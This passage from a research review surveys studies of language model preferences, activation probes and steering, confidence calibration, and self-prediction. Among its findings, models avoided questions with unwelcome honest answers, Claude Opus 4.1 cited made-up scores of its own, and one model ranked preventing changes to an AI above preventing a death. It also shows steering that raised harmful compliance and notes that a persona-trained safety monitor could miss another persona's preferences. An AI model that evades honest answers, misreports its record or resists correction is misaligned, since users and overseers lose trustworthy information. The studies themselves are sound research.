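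In one experiment, models chose which of two countries had, for example, "better vibes" or a higher life expectancy. For Llama 3.3 70B, changing the writing task significantly altered the choices in 22 of 60 comparisons. Rewording the question did so in 3 of 30, and changing the temperature did so in 8 of 150. Rewording the question alone would therefore have missed most of the instability.

Another experiment repeated the utility method with 50 outcomes. The broad order was stable, with an average correlation of 0.96 between the rankings from any two contexts. Models generally preferred saving a life to receiving money, and receiving money to owing it. But 60.8% of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least one pair of contexts, with the largest changes in animal welfare and human life. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, it ranked preventing changes to an AI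 above preventing one death in six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions when writing the video script, and for none in the other contexts.

Exchange rates, the ratios of one outcome's utility to another's, were less stable. Trhlik and colleagues calculated them in each of the five contexts, and for the median pair of outcomes, the largest ratio was 2.47 times the smallest. Some of this spread comes from the method, since the largest of five noisy estimates will exceed the smallest even if context has no effect. The ratios also depend on where utility is set to zero, which Trhlik and colleagues placed at "no change". Still, a published exchange rate, such as GPT-4o's for American and Japanese lives, should not be read as a fixed property of the model.

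The models' choices may have changed without any shift in their own preferences. A model writing a Reddit post may choose what would fit such a post, much as a speechwriter can argue for lower taxes for one client and higher taxes for another without changing their mind. Trhlik and colleagues leave open whether the models' preferences changed or only their guesses about what the user expected. The neutral prompt does not settle what a model really prefers either, because it also produced a distinctive style of reasoning, formal and full of hedges.

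### Allowing "equal" and "depends"

Forcing a model to choose can create the appearance of a preference, a problem that also affects word association tests. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) measured how 24 models ranked 16 values, such as truthfulness, privacy and creativity. They tested the models in January, with and without the extra answers "Equal Preference" and "Depends". To measure stated preferences, they asked the models to compare the values in the abstract. To measure revealed preferences, they asked the models to choose between actions in 3,000 dilemmas, where each action favoured some values over others. The dilemmas were imaginary, so "revealed" here means only that the model chose an action in a specific situation.

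How closely the two rankings matched depended heavily on whether models could give neutral answers. Mahajan and colleagues measured the match with a rank correlation, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. When models had to choose in both parts, the correlation varied widely between them. Allowing neutral answers only in the abstract comparisons raised the correlation for most models, from about 0.2 to about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B. When both parts allowed neutral answers, many correlations fell to around zero or below.

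The improvement suggests that models' choices match their stated preferences more closely when the models could have declined to state one. The later fall is harder to interpret, because Mahajan and colleagues left neutral answers out of both rankings. Some models gave neutral answers to nearly every dilemma, so their revealed rankings were based on the few choices that remained. A low correlation may then reflect too little data rather than a conflict between a model's stated and revealed preferences.

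A neutral answer can also mean several things. A person who says that choosing between honesty and kindness depends on the situation may care deeply about both. A model may answer "Depends" because it weighs the details, because it has no relevant preference, or because its developers trained it to avoid taking sides. In the abstract comparisons, each model gave neutral answers between 48.2% and 100% of the time. Whatever the cause, forcing a choice hides much of this uncertainty.

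### Preferred outcomes as incentives

If a model prefers some outcomes to others, it might work harder to bring about the ones it prefers. Zhou and Ackerman tested this by asking their seven models to write essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and to translate Chinese into English. Each prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's work won. They compared work done for an outcome in the top third of the model's own ranking with work done for one in the bottom third. A panel of three language models, which could not see the promised outcomes, judged which piece was better.

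Three further comparisons checked whether the models could vary the quality of their work and whether the judges would notice. The table shows how often the judges preferred the first version, with ties excluded.

| Comparison | First version preferred | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome against low-ranked outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Instruction to make a strong effort against none | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
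| "World-class" writer or translator against "skilled" | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

Promising models a preferred outcome made no detectable difference to the quality of their work across 8,400 pairs of texts. Judges did rate the work higher when the models were instructed to make an effort, so the models had not already reached their best and the judges could recognise better work. The models did poorer work when the promised outcome was harmful, so a promised consequence can affect quality. But Zhou and Ackerman chose the harmful outcomes because developers had probably trained models to avoid them, so the poorer work may reflect this training rather than the models' own rankings.

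These results are strong evidence that a coherent ranking need not act as an incentive, but they do not rule out other effects on behaviour. Zhou and Ackerman describe an earlier study in which models' preferences matched the advice they gave on donations and the requests they refused, although the effects on task performance were mixed or absent. It is also unclear how much better a person would write to win funding for one distant cause instead of another. A person's preferences might influence which charity they recommend without changing how carefully they translate a paragraph.

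### Choosing between real tasks

The outcomes in these experiments were hypothetical, so a model's choice had no consequences. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models, ranging from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-5.4, choose between tasks and begin the one they picked. Wang and colleagues criticise an earlier comparison of stated and revealed preferences because its "revealed" choices concerned imaginary cases, such as a runaway trolley. By the same standard, the dilemmas Mahajan and colleagues used would not reveal preferences either.

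In one experiment, a model chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task, such as converting 5 or 10 temperatures from Fahrenheit to Celsius. Some tasks were tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, and others were creative, such as inventing metaphors. For a given output length, models usually chose the shorter version more often when the task was tedious than when it was creative. More capable models showed a larger difference, though the trend was modest without the Gemini models (a correlation of 0.49).

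In another experiment, the models chose which of two questions to answer, with most of the questions taken from Quora. They preferred to explain concepts and solve technical problems, and tended to avoid ethical judgments and requests for recommendations. They also avoided questions to which an honest answer would probably be unwelcome. Wang and colleagues estimated that this lowered a question's rating by 310 points on the Elo scale used in chess, which means that, other things being equal, a model would choose such a question only about 14% of the time. A user who received no answer might never learn that the model had avoided telling them something unpleasant.

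Wang and colleagues also report that models seek "leisure". They let models write about anything, then created questions that would produce similar text. Nearly every model preferred these questions to those in every other category. But the models may have favoured familiar writing more than leisure, because language models helped to create the leisure questions, while people wrote the others. Wang and colleagues found that models prefer well-written questions in general, and other researchers have found that models rate text more highly when they can predict it easily.

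Carrying out a task makes the choice less hypothetical, but it does not settle what is at stake for the model. For a person, sorting 160 words takes time and is boring. Wang and colleagues treat the work itself as the stake, but whether the work burdens a model at all is part of the dispute. They define a preference modestly, as a stable disposition to choose certain tasks. They argue that training does not easily explain many of these dispositions, since developers often reward models for completing tedious work. However, developers may also reward accuracy and brevity, and a longer list offers more chances to make a mistake.

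### Costs and rewards in a virtual building

Another way to test a preference is to attach a disadvantage to acting on it. In *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, Tagliabue and Dung (2025) first asked Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 what they would most like to talk about. They then placed each model in a virtual building with four rooms of letters. One room contained letters about the model's stated interests, such as consciousness. The letters in the other rooms contained coding problems, repetitive tasks and criticism of the model. After a tour, the model could move between rooms, read and answer letters, or wait.

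The researchers ran ten sessions in each of three conditions. In the free condition, entering rooms cost nothing. In the cost condition, the model started with 200 coins and paid 20 each time it entered its preferred room, 10 for coding or repetitive tasks, and 2 for criticism. In the reward condition, the model started with no coins and earned 2 each time it entered its preferred room, 10 for coding or repetitive tasks, and 20 for criticism. The table shows the average number of letters read per session.

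| Model and condition | Stated interests | Coding | Repetitive tasks | Criticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4, free | 4.6 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| Opus 4, costs | 6.0 | 3.5 | 3.1 | 4.0 |
| Opus 4, rewards | 3.6 | 2.3 | 1.7 | 3.3 |
| Sonnet 4, free | 9.8 | 3.1 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Sonnet 4, costs | 3.8 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 3.6 |
| Sonnet 4, rewards | 2.5 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 4.6 |

With no coins involved, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 read more letters about the subjects they had said they liked than any others. Opus 4 continued to do so in the other conditions, though only narrowly when criticism paid best. Sonnet 4's preference almost disappeared when it had to pay coins and reversed when it could earn them. Sonnet 3.7 showed hardly any preference when no coins were involved, doing 26% of its reading in the preferred room. When criticism paid best, it read more letters in the criticism room than in any other.

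The free condition is good evidence that the stated interests of Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 predicted their behaviour. Their spending is harder to interpret because coins were useful only for entering rooms, and nobody told the models whether to save or spend them. A model could also pay once and read several letters. Paying ten times as much for a preferred room may therefore show only that the model had no reason to economise. Opus 4 sometimes acted as if it had run out of coins when it had plenty, and Sonnet 4 often got stuck in loops.

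Tagliabue and Dung call their results promising but are uncertain whether they measured the models' welfare. In a second experiment, they gave models a psychological questionnaire about wellbeing. The answers generally changed when they altered the prompt in ways that should not matter, such as asking for a flower emoji after every word.

### A preference direction in activations

All of this evidence concerns what models choose, not how they choose. Mazeika and colleagues had found that probes could predict utilities from a model's activations, so the activations contained some information about preferences. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, May 2026) tested whether two models with downloadable weights, Google's Gemma-3-27B and Alibaba's Qwen-3.5-122B, use such information.

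Gilg and colleagues began with 6,000 tasks, including ordinary user requests, mathematics problems and harmful requests. Each model repeatedly chose which of two tasks to complete, and they used these choices to fit a utility for each task. They then gave the model one task at a time and recorded its activations at the marker that ends the user's message. They trained a linear probe on 4,000 of these tasks to predict a task's utility from the activations. The probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. The weights define a direction in the model's activation space, which they call the preference vector.

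On new tasks, the probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.867 with the utilities for Gemma and 0.943 for Qwen. When the researchers left a topic out of training and predicted utilities for tasks on that topic, the correlations were 0.834 and 0.872. An instruction such as "you adore cheese" raised the probe's score for tasks about cheese, and across many such instructions the changes in score closely matched the changes in the model's choices.

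A probe could make good predictions just by recognising the topic of a task if, for example, the model tends to choose mathematics and avoid harmful requests. Gilg and colleagues therefore trained a baseline to predict the same utilities from the same text, using embeddings from a separate model, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, instead of the activations of the model making the choices. The probes for both models predicted the utilities more accurately than this baseline did.

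The researchers then told Gemma to play an evil character. They took 500 harmful requests, paired each with a harmless one on the same topic, and supplied an answer that fulfilled the request. The table shows the average score for harmful requests minus the average for harmless ones, measured at the end of the answer.

| Measure | Default assistant | Evil character |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on Gemma's activations | −4.52 | +1.15 |
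| Text-only baseline | −3.23 | −1.01 |

When the model played the evil character, the probe scored harmful tasks higher than harmless ones, while the baseline still scored them lower. The probe was trained only on the default assistant's choices, yet its scores reversed, so it seems to track something closer to what the model currently favours than to whether a task is harmless. However, the reversal appeared only in Gemma and only at the end of the answer. In Qwen, and in both models at the end of the user's message, the difference shrank towards zero without changing sign.

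The baseline did better in some tests than this result suggests. It separated harmful from harmless requests better than the probe at the end of the user's message, and its scores for true and false statements reversed when the prompt told the model to lie. Text alone therefore carries some information about what a character would favour. The evidence that the probe found more than this comes largely from the reversal in Gemma and the steering experiments.

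To steer Gemma, Gilg and colleagues added the preference vector to its activations on the text of one task and subtracted it on the text of the other. As they varied the strength and sign, the probability that Gemma chose the first task went from about 1% to about 99%. A random direction of the same size had no effect. Steering worked even when one task was harmful and the other harmless. In a separate test, steering in the positive direction raised the share of harmful requests that Gemma fulfilled from 0% to 65%.

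Steering shows that changing this direction changes Gemma's choices, which the behavioural experiments could not show. The direction can therefore play part of the role that an evaluation plays in a person. But the same method did not work on Qwen, even though the probe predicted Qwen's choices better than Gemma's, so a direction that predicts a model's preferences does not necessarily control them. Gilg and colleagues also found other directions that predicted the choices, so the preference vector is not the only place where Gemma represents them.

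### Whether the preference belongs to the model or the character

Gilg and colleagues use "persona" to mean a character that a model can play. By default, a chatbot plays a helpful assistant, whose preferences come partly from its developers' training. The evil persona's utilities had a correlation of −0.146 with the assistant's, so using the assistant's preferences to predict the evil persona's choices would work slightly worse than guessing. Yet when the probe trained on the assistant was applied to Gemma's activations under the evil persona, its predictions had a weak but positive correlation of 0.243 with that persona's utilities.

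The preference vector also steered the choices of every other persona tested. Across six personas, the average probability of choosing the steered task went from about 5% to about 95%. This suggests that Gemma's personas partly share the same machinery for choosing but differ in which tasks they favour.

Adding the vector to the text of a harmless task made the evil persona choose that task instead of a harmful one. This counts against the explanation that the vector represents obedience to the persona prompt, because strengthening obedience should make the evil persona choose harmful tasks. Gilg and colleagues accept that other explanations remain, such as the vector making a task more prominent in the context.

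On this evidence, what a model prefers depends mainly on its persona. Gilg and colleagues found no clear sign of hidden preferences that all personas share. Their result also fits the finding that models favour whichever name a system prompt gives them. They suggest that personas are better candidates than models for having lives that can go well or badly, since that seems to require broadly consistent preferences, but they do not claim that any persona has experiences.

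The evidence for shared machinery comes mainly from personas created by prompts. Gilg and colleagues also tested a version of Qwen-3.5-122B fine-tuned into a sadistic persona. A probe trained on the default assistant almost entirely failed to predict the sadist's preferences, and a probe trained on the sadist did no better on the assistant's. Larger models may keep the preferences of different personas more separate, or fine-tuning may change how a model represents them. Either way, a safety monitor trained on the assistant's activations could fail to detect a different persona's preferences.

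## Whether a model's confidence tracks its accuracy

Researchers can ask a model how sure it is of an answer and then check whether the answer is right, a check that isn't available for its stated preferences. If its confidence tracks its accuracy, the model may be monitoring its own knowledge. It may also just be detecting which questions look hard, as a student can when glancing through an exam in a subject they have never studied.

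### Calibration and sensitivity

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. It has metacognitive sensitivity if its confidence is higher on right answers than on wrong ones.

Researchers usually measure calibration by the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort answers into bins by confidence, find the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and average the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more answers:

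ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total. A perfectly calibrated model has an ECE of zero. Suppose a model gives 60 answers with 90% confidence and gets 48 of them (80%) right, then gives 40 answers with 60% confidence and gets 24 of them (60%) right. Its ECE is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06.

A model that reports 90% confidence every time and is right 90% of the time also has an ECE of zero, but it has no sensitivity, because its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers. Another model with the same accuracy might give 60% whenever it is right and 50% whenever it is wrong. Its ECE is very poor, at 0.41, but a user who knew this pattern could identify every mistake.

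The type-2 ROC curve measures sensitivity. Type 2 refers to judgments about one's own answers, and type 1 refers to the answers themselves. For each confidence cutoff, the curve plots the share of right answers above the cutoff against the share of wrong answers above it. The area under the curve is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. The model that always gives 90% confidence scores 0.5, which is chance, and the model that gives 60% when it is right and 50% when it is wrong scores 1.

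This area partly reflects how good a model is at the task, as *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) points out for measures of sensitivity in general. Psychologists use meta-d′ to correct for that. They start from d′, which measures how well someone tells two kinds of thing apart, such as true and false statements:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

The measure d′ equals z(H) − z(F), where H is the share of true statements the person calls true, F is the share of false statements the person calls true, and z converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve. If H is 84% and F is 16%, d′ is about 2. Meta-d′ is the d′ that an ideal judge would need for their confidence to separate right from wrong answers as well as this person's does. The M-ratio is meta-d′ divided by d′. If meta-d′ is 1.2 in this example, the M-ratio is 0.6, so the confidence ratings reflect only some of the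 information behind the answers. A ratio above 1 means the ratings reflect information the person did not use in answering.

Meta-d′ is sometimes undefined for language models. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026) therefore measures how much of the uncertainty about whether an answer is correct disappears once we know the model's confidence. By this measure, the least accurate model in the study had the most informative confidence.

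### What models say about their confidence

Kadavath and colleagues found in 2022 that models could assign well-calibrated scores to the options in multiple-choice questions and evaluate their own answers rather well (described in *Agentic Large Language Models*, 2026). The models could also learn to predict, before seeing the options, whether they knew an answer. But later training with human feedback made GPT-4's answer probabilities less well calibrated, possibly because the systems that scored its answers in training gave higher scores to confident ones.

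Many commercial models do not provide these probabilities, so researchers often ask for verbal confidence, stated as a number or phrase. Models asked this way are mostly overconfident, and their ratings cluster on a few values. Liu and colleagues describe a study by Dai, covering models up to GPT-5.2, in which more than 75% of ratings on a scale from 0 to 100 fell on just three values. A scale from 0 to 20 gave better M-ratios. Small models do even worse. In *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026), models gave the highest possible rating about 92% of the time on average, and the area under the type-2 curve ranged from 0.527 to 0.683.

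Larger models' confidence can track their accuracy much better on some tasks. In *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026), GPT-5 scored 0.919 for metacognitive sensitivity on 108 medical questions, while the smaller GPT-5 nano scored 0.644. Another model made no mistakes, so its sensitivity was undefined, a problem that will become more common as models improve. Sensitivity can also vary by task within one model. *The Metacognitive Probe* (2026) found that Gemini 2.5 Flash's confidence tracked its accuracy fairly well on one set of questions (rank correlation 0.55). On a set of twelve factual questions, it gave 100% confidence eleven times and 95% once, whether or not it was right. However, four of the study's five tasks did not meet its own standard for reliability.

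Few studies have compared models with people. Liu and colleagues report that commercial models have shown better sensitivity than people on some tasks, such as predicting the results of American football games, but these experiments often used fewer than 50 items. Cash and colleagues found that people could adjust their confidence after a task based on how well they had done, but models struggled to do so.

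The newest models in this research include GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. No comparable results appear to be available for the models that have since replaced them.

### The effect of reasoning training

Training a model to reason at length gives it more chance to notice errors, but the evidence is mixed on whether this improves its self-assessment. Liu and colleagues describe experiments by Sha and colleagues in which long reasoning improved models' answers but reduced their sensitivity. Training smaller models on a large model's reasoning also reduced sensitivity. All the tasks involved manipulating digits, so the results may not hold for other kinds of task. Liu and colleagues also describe a study by Barkan and colleagues in which reasoning models were no better than others at predicting whether they would succeed at a task.

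Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, cite more favourable results from Podolak and Verma and from Yoon and colleagues, in which reasoning models rated their confidence more accurately after reasoning for longer. However, Moran and Whiting suggest that the usual reward for reasoning encourages overconfidence. A model earns a point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for admitting uncertainty, so a confident guess always has the higher expected reward. Developers can change this by also rewarding calibrated confidence, and training can improve a model's monitoring of its own knowledge. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) reports that training Qwen models to say correctly whether they knew an answer increased the area under the type-2 curve at every model size.

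*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) used the length of a model's answer to predict whether it was correct on a set of mathematics problems. The average area under the ROC curve was 0.872 for reasoning models and 0.878 for the others, so length was about equally informative for both. A program that counts words can therefore distinguish correct from incorrect answers well on these problems without access to the model's internal states.

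### Judging how hard a question looks

Question difficulty is the main alternative explanation for good confidence ratings. Models learn from text what people find hard, and different models tend to fail on the same questions. A model could therefore be well calibrated, and even fairly sensitive, by estimating how often models in general get a question right. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025) found that cues in the question explain much of what earlier work had credited to self-awareness.

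Moran and Whiting tested this by comparing models with each other. They asked 20 models, from Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, whether they could answer nearly 5,000 questions from six collections, then had them try. If confidence tracks accuracy, Claude should do better than Gemini on questions that Claude says it can answer and Gemini says it can't. For factual questions, the relationship between confidence and accuracy in these comparisons averaged 0.037, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. This small effect disappeared among pairs of models with similar overall accuracy.

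They also asked one or two models per collection the same question about their abilities 20 times and compared the share of "yes" answers with the average judgment of all the models. The table shows the area under the curve for predicting whether the named model would succeed.

| Questions and model | Model's own judgments | Average of all models |
|---|---|---|
| General facts, Claude 3 Haiku | 0.622 | 0.750 |
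| General facts, GPT-4o | 0.731 | 0.751 |
| Exam questions in many subjects, GPT-4o | 0.632 | 0.630 |
| Mathematics, GPT-4o | 0.630 | 0.742 |
| Olympiad mathematics, Mistral Medium 3.1 | 0.664 | 0.728 |
| Scientific programming, Llama 3.1 70B | 0.590 | 0.657 |
| Law, Gemini Flash | 0.474 | 0.532 |

The average of all models did better in every row but one, where the two were almost equal. Some of this advantage may come from averaging, which cancels out individual models' errors, so the comparison between pairs is more direct evidence.

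In an apparent exception, differences in confidence on one collection of mathematics problems predicted differences in success even between equally accurate models. This effect came from pairs in which only one model had reasoning training. When asked whether they could solve a problem, the reasoning models often solved it and reported how it went, which doesn't require knowing their abilities in advance.

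Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, trained models to predict success from the question alone. Llama 3 70B predicted its own results on the multiple-choice exam MMLU with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen2.5 72B predicted Llama's results with 78.2% accuracy. Both figures are weaker evidence than they seem, because Llama gets 78.3% of MMLU questions right and a rule that always predicted success would have been about as accurate.

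A model may still have private information that these comparisons miss. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, looked for it with probes trained on activations at the end of a question, before the model answers. One probe predicted a model's success from that model's own activations, and another predicted the same model's success from a different model's activations. The two probes were usually about equally accurate across all questions. But the models both succeeded or both failed on about 80% of the factual questions, so signs that one would succeed usually predicted the other's success too.

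Ashuach and colleagues then looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On factual questions, a model's own activations now predicted its correctness better than the other model's activations did, by about 5%, for all three models tested (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B). On mathematics, they gave no advantage. Shared difficulty cannot explain the factual result, because a question that is hard for both models would not separate them. The choice of questions does exaggerate the gap, since any sign in the second model's activations that it will succeed now favors the wrong prediction about the first. It is also unclear whether the models use this information when they state or act on their confidence.

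### Answering, delegating and trying again

Animals cannot say how confident they are, so researchers let them skip difficult trials and observe when they do. In *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, Ackerman (2025) adapted this idea for 17 models and model settings, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, all released between early 2024 and August 2025.

In the Delegate Game, a model and a teammate try to get as many questions right as possible. The model first sees 50 earlier questions and whether the teammate answered each one correctly. It then answers each new question itself or passes it to the teammate. Ackerman had already tested the model on the same questions, so a model that monitors itself should tend to answer the ones it got right before and delegate the ones it got wrong.

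To separate this from judging difficulty, Ackerman controlled for topic, answer type, question length, the share of non-letter characters and, where available, human difficulty ratings. For some models, the analysis also controlled for the model's own estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer. The remaining correlation between earlier success and the decision to answer was significant for many models, but it never exceeded 0.3, and few models showed it on all four sets of questions. Newer models generally did better.

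Whether a model answered correctly earlier is a crude measure of its confidence, because a model can be confident and wrong. Ackerman also used entropy, which is low when a model puts nearly all its probability on one answer and high when it spreads the probability evenly. The correlation between low entropy and answering rather than delegating reached nearly 0.5 for the best model. The correlation was weaker but still present when models had to decide before producing any answer, which counts against the explanation that the delegate option was simply competing with the possible answers for probability.

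Models used this information poorly. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet helped its team beat the better of the two players' individual scores, by 5.4 percentage points on science questions and 8.6 on factual ones. Several models delegated more when the answer was a number, although they did better than average on such questions. OpenAI's models rarely delegated. Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes cited a made-up earlier score of its own to justify a decision, such as 22% in one explanation and 64% in another.

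The controls make it less likely that models simply rely on wording or topic, but they don't include how often other models got each question right. A model could still pass by estimating which questions language models generally find hard. Ackerman accepts that some cues may remain.

In the Second Chance Game, the model sees a question from the earlier test without its original answer. The prompt says the answer was wrong and asks for a different one, so the model has to work out what it would have said. Models sometimes change their answers for no clear reason, so Ackerman compared the results with those from a version in which the prompt said the answer had been "lost in transmission". If a model changed 20% of its answers in that version and 60% in the game, its score would be (60 − 20) / (100 − 20) = 0.5. The best models scored about 0.5.

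A model could also change more answers by choosing at random, picking implausible options or becoming less consistent. Ackerman checked for these, and only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini passed every check on both sets of questions. But all the models tested were more likely to change answers they had been unsure of, whereas a person who could foresee their own answers would find it easiest to avoid the ones they were sure of. No group appears to have repeated either game on newer models.

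Whether a model should hand over a task also depends on the relative costs of mistakes and referrals. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) had eight models predict outcomes such as loan approvals and then either act on the prediction or refer the case to a person. If a mistake costs c_w and the prediction has probability p of being right, acting on it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × c_w. The model should act only when this is less than c_l, the cost of a referral, which means p must be above 1 − c_l/c_w. If a mistake costs four times as much as a referral, that threshold is 75%.

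The accuracy at which a model was as likely to act as to refer a case was about 53% for GPT-5 mini and about 91% for GPT-5 nano. Telling GPT-5 mini the costs and letting it reason longer raised its share of correct decisions from 64.7% to 87.1%. However, the prompt included an accuracy figure for each case, so this experiment mainly tests whether a model can act on a probability it reads, not whether it monitors itself. Without that figure, GPT-5 mini behaved as if it expected to be right 80% of the time, close to its actual 78%. But its estimates for particular kinds of case ranged from 38 percentage points too low to 27 points too high, and these errors largely cancelled out in the average.

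### Changing an internal confidence signal

Steering can show whether a model uses a confidence signal or merely has one. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026), four models first answered 1,000 multiple-choice questions, then repeated them with the option not to answer. GPT-4o declined 56.6% of them, and its accuracy on the rest rose from 63.7% to 69.1%. Its first-round confidence was about ten times as strong a predictor of which questions it would decline as the question's difficulty, its content or the ease of finding relevant information.

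They then steered Gemma 3 27B by adding or subtracting the difference between its average activations on high-confidence and low-confidence questions while it responded to new ones. The model declined 66.5% of questions with the strongest steering they tried toward low confidence and 7.0% with steering toward high confidence, compared with 28.2% without steering.

This is weaker evidence than the size of the swing suggests. The researchers classed a question as high-confidence if the model gave its best answer a much higher probability than the option to decline. The direction may therefore partly represent answering rather than declining, in which case adding it would reduce refusals even if it had little to do with confidence.

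Two other findings from the study are better evidence of monitoring. In all four models, verbal confidence predicted which questions the model would decline, even after accounting for the probabilities of its answers, so the decision drew on more than those probabilities. Gemma's activations at the end of the question, before the options appeared, also contained almost no information about its later confidence, so its confidence on these questions must have come from processing the options rather than from how hard the question looked. But its activations just before answering separated right from wrong answers only modestly, with an area under the curve of 0.59, which suggests that a model can act consistently on its confidence even when that confidence is a poor guide to accuracy.

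Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, avoided the problem with the option to decline by asking Gemma only to rate an answer it had already given. They found a confidence signal at the line break right after the answer, before Gemma had to state a rating. Steering there changed the rating, while steering just before the answer did not. They also replaced the activations at the line break with those from a different question. When that question had a low-confidence answer, Gemma's stated confidence fell, even though the original question and answer were unchanged. Swaps between two high-confidence questions did not have this effect, so the fall was not just a result of disrupting the activations.

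These experiments are good evidence that an internal signal controls Gemma's stated confidence. Probabilities alone did not account for the signal, and Kumaran and colleagues interpret it as an evaluation of how well the answer fits the question. Such an evaluation goes beyond the simple case Singh and colleagues warn about, in which confidence tracks accuracy only because both depend on the evidence that selected the answer.

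A model can evaluate an answer without treating it as its own, as a teacher does when marking an exam. When Xiao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 72B and Llama 3 70B to judge answers as well as questions, Qwen was better than Llama at telling whether Llama's answers were right. Qwen could also answer more of the questions correctly, and this mattered more for judging an answer than having written it.

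## Whether models can predict and describe their own behaviour

A confidence rating predicts only whether an answer is right. Researchers have also asked models to predict what they will say, to report how they weigh options and to describe habits they acquired in training. An accurate report could depend on the model's internal states, but the model could also have learned it from examples or worked it out from general knowledge.

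### Predicting one's own answers

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, introduced a test that several later studies adapt. They gave a model a prompt, such as the start of a sentence from Wikipedia, and recorded its answer. In a separate conversation, they repeated the prompt and asked what the second character of the model's answer would be. In other cases, they asked whether the answer would be an even number, or whether the model would choose the option that brought more wealth. The model had to reply without writing out any reasoning.

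At first, models predicted their own behaviour about as well as if they had always guessed the most common answer. Binder and colleagues then trained each model on 30,000 examples about its own answers and tested it on kinds of prompt left out of the training. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6% to 49.4%.

Binder and colleagues tested whether this improvement came entirely from the examples, which show how the model tends to answer, by training a second model on the same examples of the first model's behaviour. This design is known as cross-prediction. Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own answers with 48.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's with 31.8%. GPT-4o predicted its own answers with 49.4% accuracy, while Llama predicted GPT-4o's with 36.6%. Each model predicted itself better than the other model did, so general ability cannot explain the difference. A shortage of examples cannot explain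 it either, because GPT-4o's predictions of Llama stopped improving after about 10,000 examples. GPT-3.5's advantage in predicting itself was only 0.8 percentage points.

In a further experiment, Binder and colleagues trained GPT-4o to answer 1,000 prompts as Claude 3.5 Sonnet would. The training included no questions about GPT-4o itself, but it also changed the model's answers to other prompts. The model's self-predictions then matched its new answers 35.4% of the time and the answers it gave before training 21.7%.

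### Simulating the answer

Binder and colleagues suggest that a model may predict a property of its answer by first computing the answer internally. Given "Near the summits of Mount", a model might continue with "Fuji". If the model is asked for the second character of its answer, its earlier layers could compute "Fuji" and its later layers could pick out the "u". GPT-4o cannot use this method to predict Llama's answers, because its computation produces its own answer rather than Llama's.

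Simulation explains both why the predictions changed when the answers did and where the method failed. Even after training, models did no better than always guessing the most common answer when they had to predict the main character's name in a story they would write, or the sentiment of a film review. A model can compute one word internally before it replies, but probably not a whole story. Models' advantage in predicting their own behaviour also disappeared when they predicted whether an answer would change after a user asked "Are you sure?" Llama predicted this about itself with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted it about Llama with 76.5%.

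Singh and colleagues accept that simulation gives a model privileged access, but point out that it does not require second-order computation. The model can use its internal "Fuji" to find a letter without representing that "Fuji" is its own intended answer.

### Comparing a model with its near twins

Another possible explanation is that a model predicts itself best because it resembles itself more than it resembles any other model. If so, it would also predict a near copy well. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) tested this in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, using 21 models with downloadable weights and between 1.5 billion and 405 billion parameters. Some were almost identical, such as versions of OLMo 2 that differed only in the random numbers at the start of training.

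They began with pairs of sentences in which one was grammatical and the other was not. They measured a model's direct preference from the probabilities it gave the two sentences:

direct preference = log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2)

They then asked the model questions such as which of two sentences was better English, and measured how strongly it favoured one reply over the other. If a model's replies draw on its own knowledge, they should match its own direct preferences better than they match those of a very similar model.

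The models judged grammar well both in their replies and in their direct preferences, so they understood the questions. But on the 294 pairs on which the models disagreed, the correlation between a model's replies and its own direct preferences never exceeded 0.25. The direct preferences of a very similar model matched the replies about as well. Song, Mahowald and Hu found the same pattern when models chose which of two words better continued a text, including texts of random words, which have no correct continuation.

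These models were not trained in self-prediction, and the models in *Looking Inward* also did poorly without such training. The two studies are therefore compatible, but *Looking Inward* did not include nearly identical models. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) concludes from both studies that each model models itself better than it models others because it has access to its own learned concepts. It also concludes that neither study shows that a model is aware of how it processes information.

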